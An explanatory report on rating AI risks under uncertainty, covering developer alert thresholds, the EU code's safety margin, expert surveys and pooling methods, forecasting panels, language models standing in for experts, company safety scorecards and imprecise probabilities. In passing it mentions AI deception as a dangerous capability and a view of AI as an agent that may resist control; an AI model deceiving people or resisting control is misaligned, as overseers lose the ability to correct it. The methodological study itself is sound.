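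These two findings are compatible because a threshold marks an ability that calls for more attention, while a risk rating also depends on how people use the model and what protections are in place. A model can cross an early warning threshold well before it is likely to cause a catastrophe. A report that gave only the low risk rating would omit the warning, while reporting the threshold alone could exaggerate the immediate danger.

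Reviewers can't always check the evidence behind a rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report when they assessed its August misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They could assess whether the reasoning held together but couldn't independently check the data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Readers need to know how much evidence outside reviewers saw before treating their support for a rating as a reason for more confidence.

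### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Below each level is an alert threshold, which marks the point at which a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it further and prepares a response.

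In August 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had reached the critical level. Google DeepMind had defined the alert in advance as a separate status, whereas OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra only after it had the results.

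An alert threshold works only if it is far enough below the critical level, and developers find that distance hard to set. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. If a new model improves faster than expected, it can pass both the alert threshold and the critical level between two rounds of tests.

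### The EU code's safety margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They may express the estimate as a single word, but they must add a safety margin before deciding that a risk is acceptable.

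The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when users connect it to new tools. The assessment may be wrong because the tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. And the safeguards may fail, as Anthropic's classifiers did on its feedback platforms. If the developer can't show that the risk is acceptable with the margin included, it must take further measures before going ahead.

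Requiring a safety margin puts the burden of proof on developers and makes uncertainty part of the decision. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance of some serious harm. With a fivefold margin, its best estimate must be 0.2% or lower. An estimate of 0.5% would fail even though it is below the limit, because it leaves too little room for error. The calculation is harder when the estimate is a word on an ordinal scale, such as "moderate".

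The code requires only that the size of the margin be appropriate to the risk. A developer that wants to release a model could choose a small margin, and a developer with no idea how uncertain its estimate is could choose almost any figure. However, signatories must explain their margins in the report they send to the EU's AI Office. The regulator can then see the estimate and the margin separately, even if the developer's public summary combines them in one word.

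## Expert surveys and pooled estimates

When tests and past records can't show how large an AI risk is, developers and regulators often ask experts. In a 2026 study of 24 AI risks, some risks with nearly the same average severity had quite different chances of catastrophe. Readers could see this only because the researchers asked each expert for a probability distribution instead of a single rating. The way researchers combine experts' answers can also hide high estimates. If three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 60%, the mean is about 22% but the median is 5%.

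### One hundred points over five levels

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions people can't explain.

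For each risk, experts spread 100 points over the five severity levels to show how bad the harm was likely to be by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Besides hiding each expert's uncertainty, a single level would have hidden differences in the range of harms that experts imagined. The researchers then averaged the experts' distributions. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if no new precautions are taken:

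| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

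The first two risks have the same mean severity, but their chances of catastrophe differ by 4.9 percentage points. This difference could easily be due to which experts took part. If the two sets of answers are independent, its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 12 points. The evidence is better for a difference between dangerous capabilities and false information, where the gap is 8.7 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 15. But these two risks have the highest and lowest chances of the five, and the widest of ten possible gaps will sometimes be large by luck.

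The mean ratings for dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05, but if the estimates are right, the expected harms differ by enough to affect decisions potentially. If harm grows tenfold at each level, as in the earlier calculations, catastrophic outcomes add 2,150 units to the expected harm from dangerous capabilities and 1,280 to that from false information.

The estimates with precautions show the same problem. Precautions lowered the chance of catastrophe from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to about 7% for competitive dynamics. Across all 24 risks, they lowered mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points, so a mean of 3.49 would fall to between 2.96 and 3.13. On a form that accepts only whole numbers, both risks would be rated 3 with or without precautions, even though precautions roughly halve the chance of catastrophe.

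Even an expert's full distribution doesn't show how likely the very worst outcomes are, because the top level covers everything from just over a million deaths to human extinction. The financial scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

The confidence intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of experts, not how much the experts know. If ten times as many experts guessed, the intervals would shrink by about two-thirds, but nobody would know any more about the risk. Saeri and colleagues caution that their panel may have been unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

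### Why experts agree more at the ends of a scale

The same panel also gave single ratings of how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and AI developers, were to each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), with the option to answer "don't know". Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one level of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (Their supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) Ratings reached consensus 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable".

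This is evidence that a middle rating often hides disagreement, but it is weaker than it looks because the ends of the scale explain part of the pattern. Someone who thinks users are even more exposed than "extremely vulnerable" suggests can only answer 5. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 levels, and each expert picks the nearest level. If the curve is centred on 5, 73% of experts choose 5 and 97% choose 4 or 5, which counts as a consensus. If it is centred on 3, with the same spread of opinions, 94% choose 2, 3 or 4, but only 47% choose 3, so there is no consensus.

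The ends of the scale probably don't explain the whole difference. The panel also reached consensus that companies supplying computing power and data were "minimally vulnerable" (a median of 2) to most risks. Answers can fall on either side of 2, so the end of the scale does little to explain why more than 60% of experts agreed on it. Some of the disagreement around 3 is therefore likely real. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether a median of 3 usually comes from many 3s with a few stray answers, or from two groups on either side.

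In Field's survey, responses to the statement that human-level AI is too far away to worry about averaged 2.98 on a five-level scale, close to the middle. The standard deviation was 1.31, compared with the 1.41 that an even spread over all five levels would give. Safety researchers averaged 1.86 and academics 3.18. Field found two clusters of beliefs in the survey as a whole. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others saw it as an agent that may resist control.

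### A confusing question with low ratings

Misunderstanding a question can produce a low rating instead of a middle one. One of the 24 risks in the Delphi study was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, but not harm to AI systems. The instructions told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which they found difficult. Several commented that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgement about how much the risk mattered.

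Experts rated the risk low, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts. They warned readers not to take the ratings as a sign that experts thought it unimportant. Experts also disagreed about whose harm to rate, since people could be harmed by wrongly believing that AI systems have feelings.

A low rating can also hide a small chance of extreme harm. One expert commented that they were more than 99.999% sure the risk amounted to nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. The median of that view is "negligible", even though nearly all of the expected harm comes from the worst case.

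### Three ways to combine probabilities

Researchers who have collected a probability from each expert usually want one figure for the group. For answers of 0.1%, 5% and 60%, the mean is 21.7% and the median is 5%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three answers become about 0.001, 0.053 and 1.5. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.043. Dividing 0.043 by 1.043 converts this back into a probability of 4.1%.

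The three methods respond very differently when one answer changes or when people with no view join the panel:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 60% | 21.7% | 5% | 4.1% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 99% | 34.7% | 5% | 14.8% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 60% | 21.7% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 60%, plus two people with no view who answer 50% | 33.0% | 50% | 13.1% |

The median stays the same however high the most worried expert's estimate is. The mean rises with that estimate but hardly changes when the least worried expert's estimate falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. With three experts, the same fall cuts the geometric mean of odds by about nine-tenths, and a single answer of exactly 0% would make it zero.

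People often recommend the median because a few extreme answers can't move it far. One careless answer has little effect, but several people giving the same uninformed answer can shift it. In the last row, two answers that really mean "don't know" raise the median from 5% to 50%. In a large panel, a few such answers would make little difference.

The best way to pool the estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the three is right and nobody can tell which, the chance of catastrophe is the mean of their estimates, for the same reason that the ordinary mean was right for the game with an unknown chance of winning. The mean also works well with severity levels, because if each expert's probabilities for the five levels add up to 100%, so do the averages. Pooling each level by geometric odds generally doesn't keep the total at 100%.

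The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the group's odds, so researchers can pool the answers before or after the evidence arrives and get the same result, which isn't true of the mean. But a developer who requires extra safeguards above a 10% risk would add them if they used the mean and not if they used either of the other two figures, even though all three come from the same answers. Publishing the individual answers lets readers see that the decision depends on the pooling method.

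### What surveys of AI researchers show

Real surveys have the same gap between mean and median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the mean as 16.2%.

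Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so for the mean to reach 16%, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Someone who reads only the 5% median would miss these high answers. The mean doesn't describe a typical researcher either, since most may have answered well below 16%.

The survey also casts doubt on the idea that experts with no view always choose the middle. *FAQ*, Grace's guide to the survey's methods, looks separately at researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. Some may have formed a reasonable opinion quickly. Others may have picked 5% because it sounds like a sensible small number, much as other people pick 50%. Grace also discusses the worry that people unused to probabilities write 5% when they mean something far smaller, such as 0.01%.

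Three versions of the extinction question had medians of 5% or 10%, so the wording made little difference to the median. It made more difference in a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, who asked AI researchers when AI systems would have subjective experience. Some respondents gave the probability for a given year, and others gave the year by which the probability would reach a given level. Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers. For 2030, the first format produced a median of 22% and a mean of 30%, while the second produced a median of 8% and a mean of 15%. Only the first format lets someone with no idea write "50%", which may explain part of the difference.

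The mean is sometimes less alarming than the median. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports an older survey in which experts gave the year by which they thought AI would have a 50% chance of matching humans at most jobs. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Experts could choose any year from the present to 5000, so a few very late answers made the mean about four decades later than the median. A government that planned around the mean would have expected much more time than most of these experts did.

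### Forecasting panels and tournaments

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A survey that collects only one best guess per person would therefore miss about half of the variation, however many people answered.

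In April and May 2026, the panel again answered a question from the previous summer about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Forecasters spread their probability over levels of impact, where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' mean level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but the share who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The experts also gave level 10 an 11% chance on average, which cannot be inferred from the mean level.

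Changes in opposite directions also largely cancel out in the mean. Among those who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Each of these changes may reflect a new argument or piece of evidence that the rest of the panel would want to hear.

A few weeks later, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. An earlier contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked about much worse outcomes. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of roughly a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. They also report tournament forecasts of between 0.01% and 0.35% for the chance of a catastrophe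 that kills at least 800 million people by 2030.

These numbers are compatible because they describe different events over different periods. An accident that kills 50 people and a disaster that kills a billion both count towards the 62%. A reader who wants to know about the most extreme harms needs forecasts for several sizes of harm, such as 50 deaths, a million and a billion. One summary rating of "AI risk" would combine a harm that forecasters think likely with one they think very unlikely, so "medium" would describe neither.

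### Asking each expert for a range

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of the Delphi method that records each expert's uncertainty. Experts give four answers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. They then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again privately. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce the errors people make when asked for a range with a preset confidence level, such as 90%.

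Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the protocol to estimate how much AI helps criminals attack small businesses with ransomware. In these attacks, criminals lock a company's files or threaten to publish them unless it pays. The researchers divided the risk into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated each part for AI systems of increasing ability, measured by the hardest task a system could solve in a standard test. Each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates and revise them after an online workshop.

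Even one expert's best guess can be misleading on its own, because people tend to report the value they think most likely, which can be well below the mean. One of the curves the researchers used has a mean of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If an expert thinks there are most likely 20 groups of attackers, but there could be as few as 10 or as many as 200, the mean is (10 + 80 + 200) / 6, or about 48. That is more than twice the best guess, because the upper end of the range is so high.

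To combine the experts' estimates, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every part of the risk from that expert's ranges, and calculated the total damage. It repeated this many times. Because all the values in each repetition come from one expert, this method avoids the problem of mixed answers in Bates's calculation.

The resulting distribution had a long upper tail, which pulled the expected damage above at least three-quarters of the simulated values. Murray and colleagues consider their figures too uncertain to use directly in decisions, but argue that publishing them lets other experts find exactly where they disagree. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), adds that people can later check a prediction of ten times as much damage, but can hardly check one of "significantly" more.

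### Whether the ranges mean anything

A range is useful only if it is wide when the expert knows little. Murray and colleagues tested this by comparing the width of each expert's ranges with how far the expert's best guesses were from the group average. An expert who disagrees with eight equally informed colleagues has some reason to be less sure, so answers far from the average should have wider ranges.

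The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the expert's distance from the group averaged 0.38, and ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group, as they should if the argument is right, while others were about as sure of their unusual answers as of their ordinary ones. A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert was wrong, because the expert may have known something the others didn't, or the whole group may have been far from the truth. The figures also cover only nine experts and one type of attack, so they are a weak guide to how experts behave in general.

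Individual answers raised other doubts. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability on one part of the risk, although AI that can do harder tasks should help attackers more. An estimate that never changes may mean the expert didn't know, even if it comes with a range and isn't a middle value. Another expert apparently overlooked the starting estimate for attacks without AI and gave a figure one third as large.

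Ranges that are too narrow can greatly understate expected harm. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a harm lies between 10 and 1,000, with a median of 100. If the harm follows a lognormal curve, the mean is 2.7 times the median, as calculated earlier. But suppose only half of this expert's "90%" ranges contain the truth. A 90% range corrected for this overconfidence would run from about 0.4 to 27,000, and the mean would be about 340 times the median. The exact multiplier depends on the shape of the curve, but any correction for overconfidence will add most to the expected harm when the range is already wide.

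It is hard to know how much to correct AI experts' estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to modelling AI risks. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Researchers can check this for questions that are soon settled, but not for catastrophes that have never happened.

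Forecasts of AI progress offer a partial check. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Most forecasters therefore seem to have expected slower progress, although one result is weak evidence of how they would judge the chance of a disaster.

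Even well-calibrated ranges may miss rare events. Murray and colleagues asked about the average damage per attack, and they doubt that people can intuitively account for the few attacks that do enormous damage. They suggest estimating those attacks separately. A decision maker might also learn more from the chance that losses will exceed a particular amount than from the expected loss.

### Language models as stand-ins for experts

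Because few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, Murray and colleagues also wrote descriptions of five imaginary experts and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, give estimates in the role of each. They could compare its estimates for the ransomware attack with those of the nine human experts. For the other eight types of attack, they relied on the model's estimates of AI's effect, which one human expert checked for implausible values.

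The model's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than theirs. These differences multiplied through the calculation, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

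The model's estimates also had thinner tails. The human experts' tails grew heavier as the AI systems they were considering became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen the most capable ones. The model's tails did not follow this pattern. The width of its ranges was also less closely related to their distance from the group average than it was for the human experts, and its predictions sometimes had a more capable AI system helping attackers less. Using these estimates to fill a gap in human expertise would risk losing the tails, where that gap matters most.

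Newer models may do better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI forecasters in May 2026 were approaching the accuracy of the combined crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, but still far behind its professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, is sceptical of studies that claim models match superforecasters but test them on questions whose answers are already known, because the models may have had access to the answers. A model that predicts ordinary events well may still give ranges that are too narrow for unprecedented events.

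The five imaginary specialists agreed with each other more than the nine real ones did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may have been too similar to produce different opinions. Five answers from one model also reflect the same training data and mistakes, so averaging them removes less error than averaging the answers of five people who learned about cyberattacks in different jobs.

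## Scorecards for safety measures and companies

A scorecard rates several options on the same list of criteria and combines the ratings into one total. Funders can use one to choose between safety measures, and watchdog groups use them to compare AI companies. If nobody can judge an option on one of the criteria, the designer has to decide what to enter, and that decision can change which option comes first. Recent scorecards of AI companies mostly give undisclosed information the worst rating or close to it, while a 2025 ranking of safety research leaves unknown ratings out.

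### One missing rating

A funder can't decide what to pay for just from how bad each risk is. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their panel how well anyone could reduce the 24 risks, and they point out that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce may call for a different response from a moderate one that is easy to fix. A scorecard for safety measures can take this into account by using criteria such as importance (how much harm the measure could prevent), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring), cost and strength of evidence.

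Suppose a funder rates two measures from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and cost, with higher cost ratings for cheaper measures. Measure A gets 4, 3 and 3. Measure B gets 4 for importance and 4 for tractability, but nobody knows what it would cost.

| Rule for the missing rating | Measure A | Measure B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the middle rating, 3 | 10 | 11 | B |
| Enter the lowest rating, 1 | 10 | 9 | A |
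| Drop the criterion and average the rest | 3.3 | 4.0 | B |
| Show the whole range | 10 | 9 to 13 | Undecided |

Dropping the criterion has the same effect as giving B a 4 for cost, the average of its other ratings, which favors B more than entering a 3 would. Under the same rule, a measure with a single rating of 5 and two unknowns would score higher than both A and B.

The best entry also depends on the criterion. If nobody has tested a measure, the evidence for it is weak, so a 1 for strength of evidence is correct. But it could still be cheap, so a 1 for cost would be as much of a guess as a 3.

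### Leaving the unknowns out

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of areas of technical safety research from a list of 105. For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that spending about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, was its two average ratings multiplied together.

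Experts could rate an area "Neutral", which counted as 3, answer "I don't know", or skip it. The researchers treated "I don't know" as missing rather than as a 3. They also removed 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either criterion and listed them in an appendix.

This avoids treating an unfamiliar area as an average one, but it makes some scores depend on very few people. The top area, forecasting which abilities AI models will gain as they grow, scored 21.25. Only three experts rated its importance, and all of them gave it a 5. If a fourth had chosen "Neutral" to hide a lack of knowledge, the score would have fallen to 19.1, roughly level with fifth place. The same extra answer would have lowered the score of the most-rated area, which had 16 ratings, by only about 0.3.

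The 29 areas missing from the ranking may just be ones that few respondents knew about, but a funder who reads only the ranking may also assume that they matter less. About one in ten of the invited experts took part, and O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

### Grading companies on what they publish

When an answer is missing from a company scorecard, the company often knows it but hasn't published it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 AI companies from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, such as whether a company states the most risk it will accept. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject reasonably well but with important gaps, so no company gets a middle score by default.

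Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%. Many of the scores are low because the company said nothing about the topic. Seven of the 12 companies, for example, got 0% for the role of internal auditors. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%.

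Companies earned credit only for practices described in their frameworks, because they might since have dropped practices they had described elsewhere, such as in a research paper. This choice affected the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Companies without a framework got no grade, whereas a company whose framework didn't mention auditors got a zero for that criterion. Six of the companies without a framework had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. If Stelling and colleagues had included these six with 0% each, the median would have fallen from 18% to about 14%.

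### Reviewers without a fixed rule

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) lets its reviewers decide how to treat missing evidence. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, then gave letter grades in up to six areas. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The average grades ranged from 0.33 for Mistral to 2.66 for Anthropic, on a scale where an F is 0 and an A+ is 4.3.

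Companies with little evidence to review usually got low grades. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F for risk assessment, where reviewers found little to assess. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral also got an F for governance, though reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

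The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how reviewers handled missing information. If one reviewer gives a company an F because it has published nothing, and another gives it a C because nobody has reported a problem, the average is a D. Readers can't distinguish that D from one based on plenty of evidence.

The Index doesn't grade subjects on which nearly every company is silent. For example, it leaves out spending on security to prevent model theft because companies rarely disclose it, although the Institute calls such practices critical.

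The five companies that answered the Institute's survey have the five highest scores, although Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Not answering may have lowered the other four companies' scores, since the answers filled gaps in the evidence and answering was itself one of the 37 indicators. But companies with better practices also have more to report. xAI stopped answering the survey and fell from fourth place to seventh, but reviewers also criticised it for serious harms, including sexualised images of children made with its Grok model.

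### Should silence score zero?

The main argument for giving silence the lowest score is that any other rule rewards companies for hiding bad results. Suppose a company's real ratings on four criteria are 5, 4, 2 and 1, which average 3. If it hides the 2 and the 1, its average rises to 4.5 when reviewers drop the missing criteria and to 3.75 when they enter a 3 for each. When they enter a 1 for each, its average falls to 2.75, so the company does better by publishing.

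When companies choose what to disclose, a middle rating for missing information is likely to be too generous. Companies have a reason to hide practices that would score below 3 and publish those that would score above it, so the practices they don't disclose will tend to be worse than average.

Some evidence suggests that scorecards can draw out information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, such as whether a company reveals how much energy it used to train a model. A zero for silence is correct here because the index measures only disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the organisers asked companies to submit their own reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The average score rose from 37 to 58.

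In 2025 the average score fell to about 41. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. New indicators and a different set of companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

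The main argument against a zero is that missing evidence of a good practice isn't evidence of a bad one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies that manage risk well but write little about it, and overrate companies that make detailed promises and break them. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. If companies can raise their scores by writing better documents, some will do that instead of improving their practices.

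Companies may also stay silent because details of security measures might help attackers, or because a detailed promise can expose them to legal claims. Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators have different expectations, so the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers background on Chinese law.

Scoring missing information as zero is easiest to defend when the company knows the answer and could safely publish it, and when readers understand that the score measures what the company has shown. It makes much less sense for an untested safety measure. Nobody is hiding the answer, so a zero can't encourage disclosure, and it ranks new ideas below familiar ones regardless of which are better.

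### How far expert judges agree

Even a scorecard with no gaps can contain ratings that another expert would reverse. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal and recorded their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of researchers from the other discussion pair. Random choices would match 50% of the time. The researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it, so discussion alone didn't help. But when the first researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%.

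The final test set contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher with strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%. A more common method, which counts only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the pairs.

These higher figures apply to clear differences, so they overstate how often experts would agree on a close choice such as the one between measures A and B. They are also rough estimates, because they come from only ten researchers. The study didn't follow up which proposals would lead to useful research, so agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right. A funder who filled the gaps with an AI model's ratings would do worse, since the best model tested matched the chosen preferences 60% of the time.

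### When to find out before ranking

Instead of choosing a rule for a missing rating, a funder can pay to find out what the rating should be. The value of information is how much better a decision is likely to be with it than without it. If no possible rating would change the decision, the information has no value for that decision, however uncertain the rating is. In the example above, learning what measure B costs would move A into first place only if B's rating were 1. With a 2 the measures would tie, and with anything higher B would stay ahead.

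To compare this value with the price of a study, the funder needs amounts of harm instead of ratings. Suppose A would prevent $10 million of harm, while B has a 50% chance of preventing $25 million and otherwise does nothing. The funder can afford only one. Choosing B straight away prevents $12.5 million on average. If a study first showed whether B works, the funder would choose B when it does and A when it doesn't, which prevents an average of 0.5 × $25 million + 0.5 × $10 million, or $17.5 million. The study is worth up to $5 million, minus any harm that happens while the funder waits.

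If the study gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whether or not B works, its value falls to $2.5 million. At 60% it is worth nothing, because even after a bad result B would be expected to prevent $10 million, the same as A.

More study can't settle every disagreement about a rating. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the reasons they disagreed. About a third of the disagreements came from misread proposals, unclear text or unfamiliarity with earlier work, which judges can often fix in minutes. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, which an experiment might resolve. But 21% came from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Experiments can't determine those weights, so the people running a scorecard have to set and state them.

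A funder would also learn little from further research on some criteria. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), at least 91% of the experts surveyed thought that all the proposed measures were technically feasible. Opinions on effectiveness varied more. Between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, depending on the type of risk. A study of how well audits work is therefore more likely to change a funder's ranking of the measures than another study of whether audits are feasible.

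## Ranges and imprecise probabilities

An assessor who doesn't know how serious a risk is can give a range instead of a middle rating, and nobody will mistake a range of 1 to 5 for a confident 3. But if the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable values, the decision depends on the rule people apply to it, and sensible rules can lead to opposite decisions.

### From an interval rating to a set of probabilities

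The simplest replacement for a single rating is an interval rating, in which the assessor gives the lowest and highest plausible levels. Someone with good evidence that a risk is moderate can write "3 to 3", and someone with no view can write "1 to 5".

An interval rating doesn't show which levels are more likely. An assessor who thinks all five levels are equally likely would write "1 to 5", and so would one who expects either negligible harm or a catastrophe. It can also be unclear why a range is wide. In *Capturing Richer Information*, Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020) distinguish ranges that describe a lack of knowledge from ranges that describe real variation. An engineer who knows a chatbot's record in detail might rate its errors "1 to 4" because some are trivial and others serious. A form should therefore state which kind of range assessors should give.

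A full distribution gives a probability for every level, so a reader can tell an even spread from a split one and calculate the expected harm. But it doesn't show how much evidence supports the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. You have watched one land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and you know nothing about the other. If you had to give a single probability of heads, it would probably be 50% for both coins, as with Ellsberg's urns.

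With imprecise probabilities, you can give 50% for the first coin and 0% to 100% for the second. Your opinion is then a set of probability distributions, which philosophers compare to a committee. Each member holds one exact opinion consistent with the evidence, and the members may disagree. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives it.

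The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book on the subject is still a standard reference, connected the lower and upper ends of a probability range to betting. Suppose you put the probability of some harm between 0.1% and 20%, and a ticket pays $1,000 if the harm occurs. You would buy the ticket for up to $1 and sell it for $200 or more, but you wouldn't trade at prices in between. Someone with an exact probability of 5% would buy at any price below $50 and sell at any price above it.

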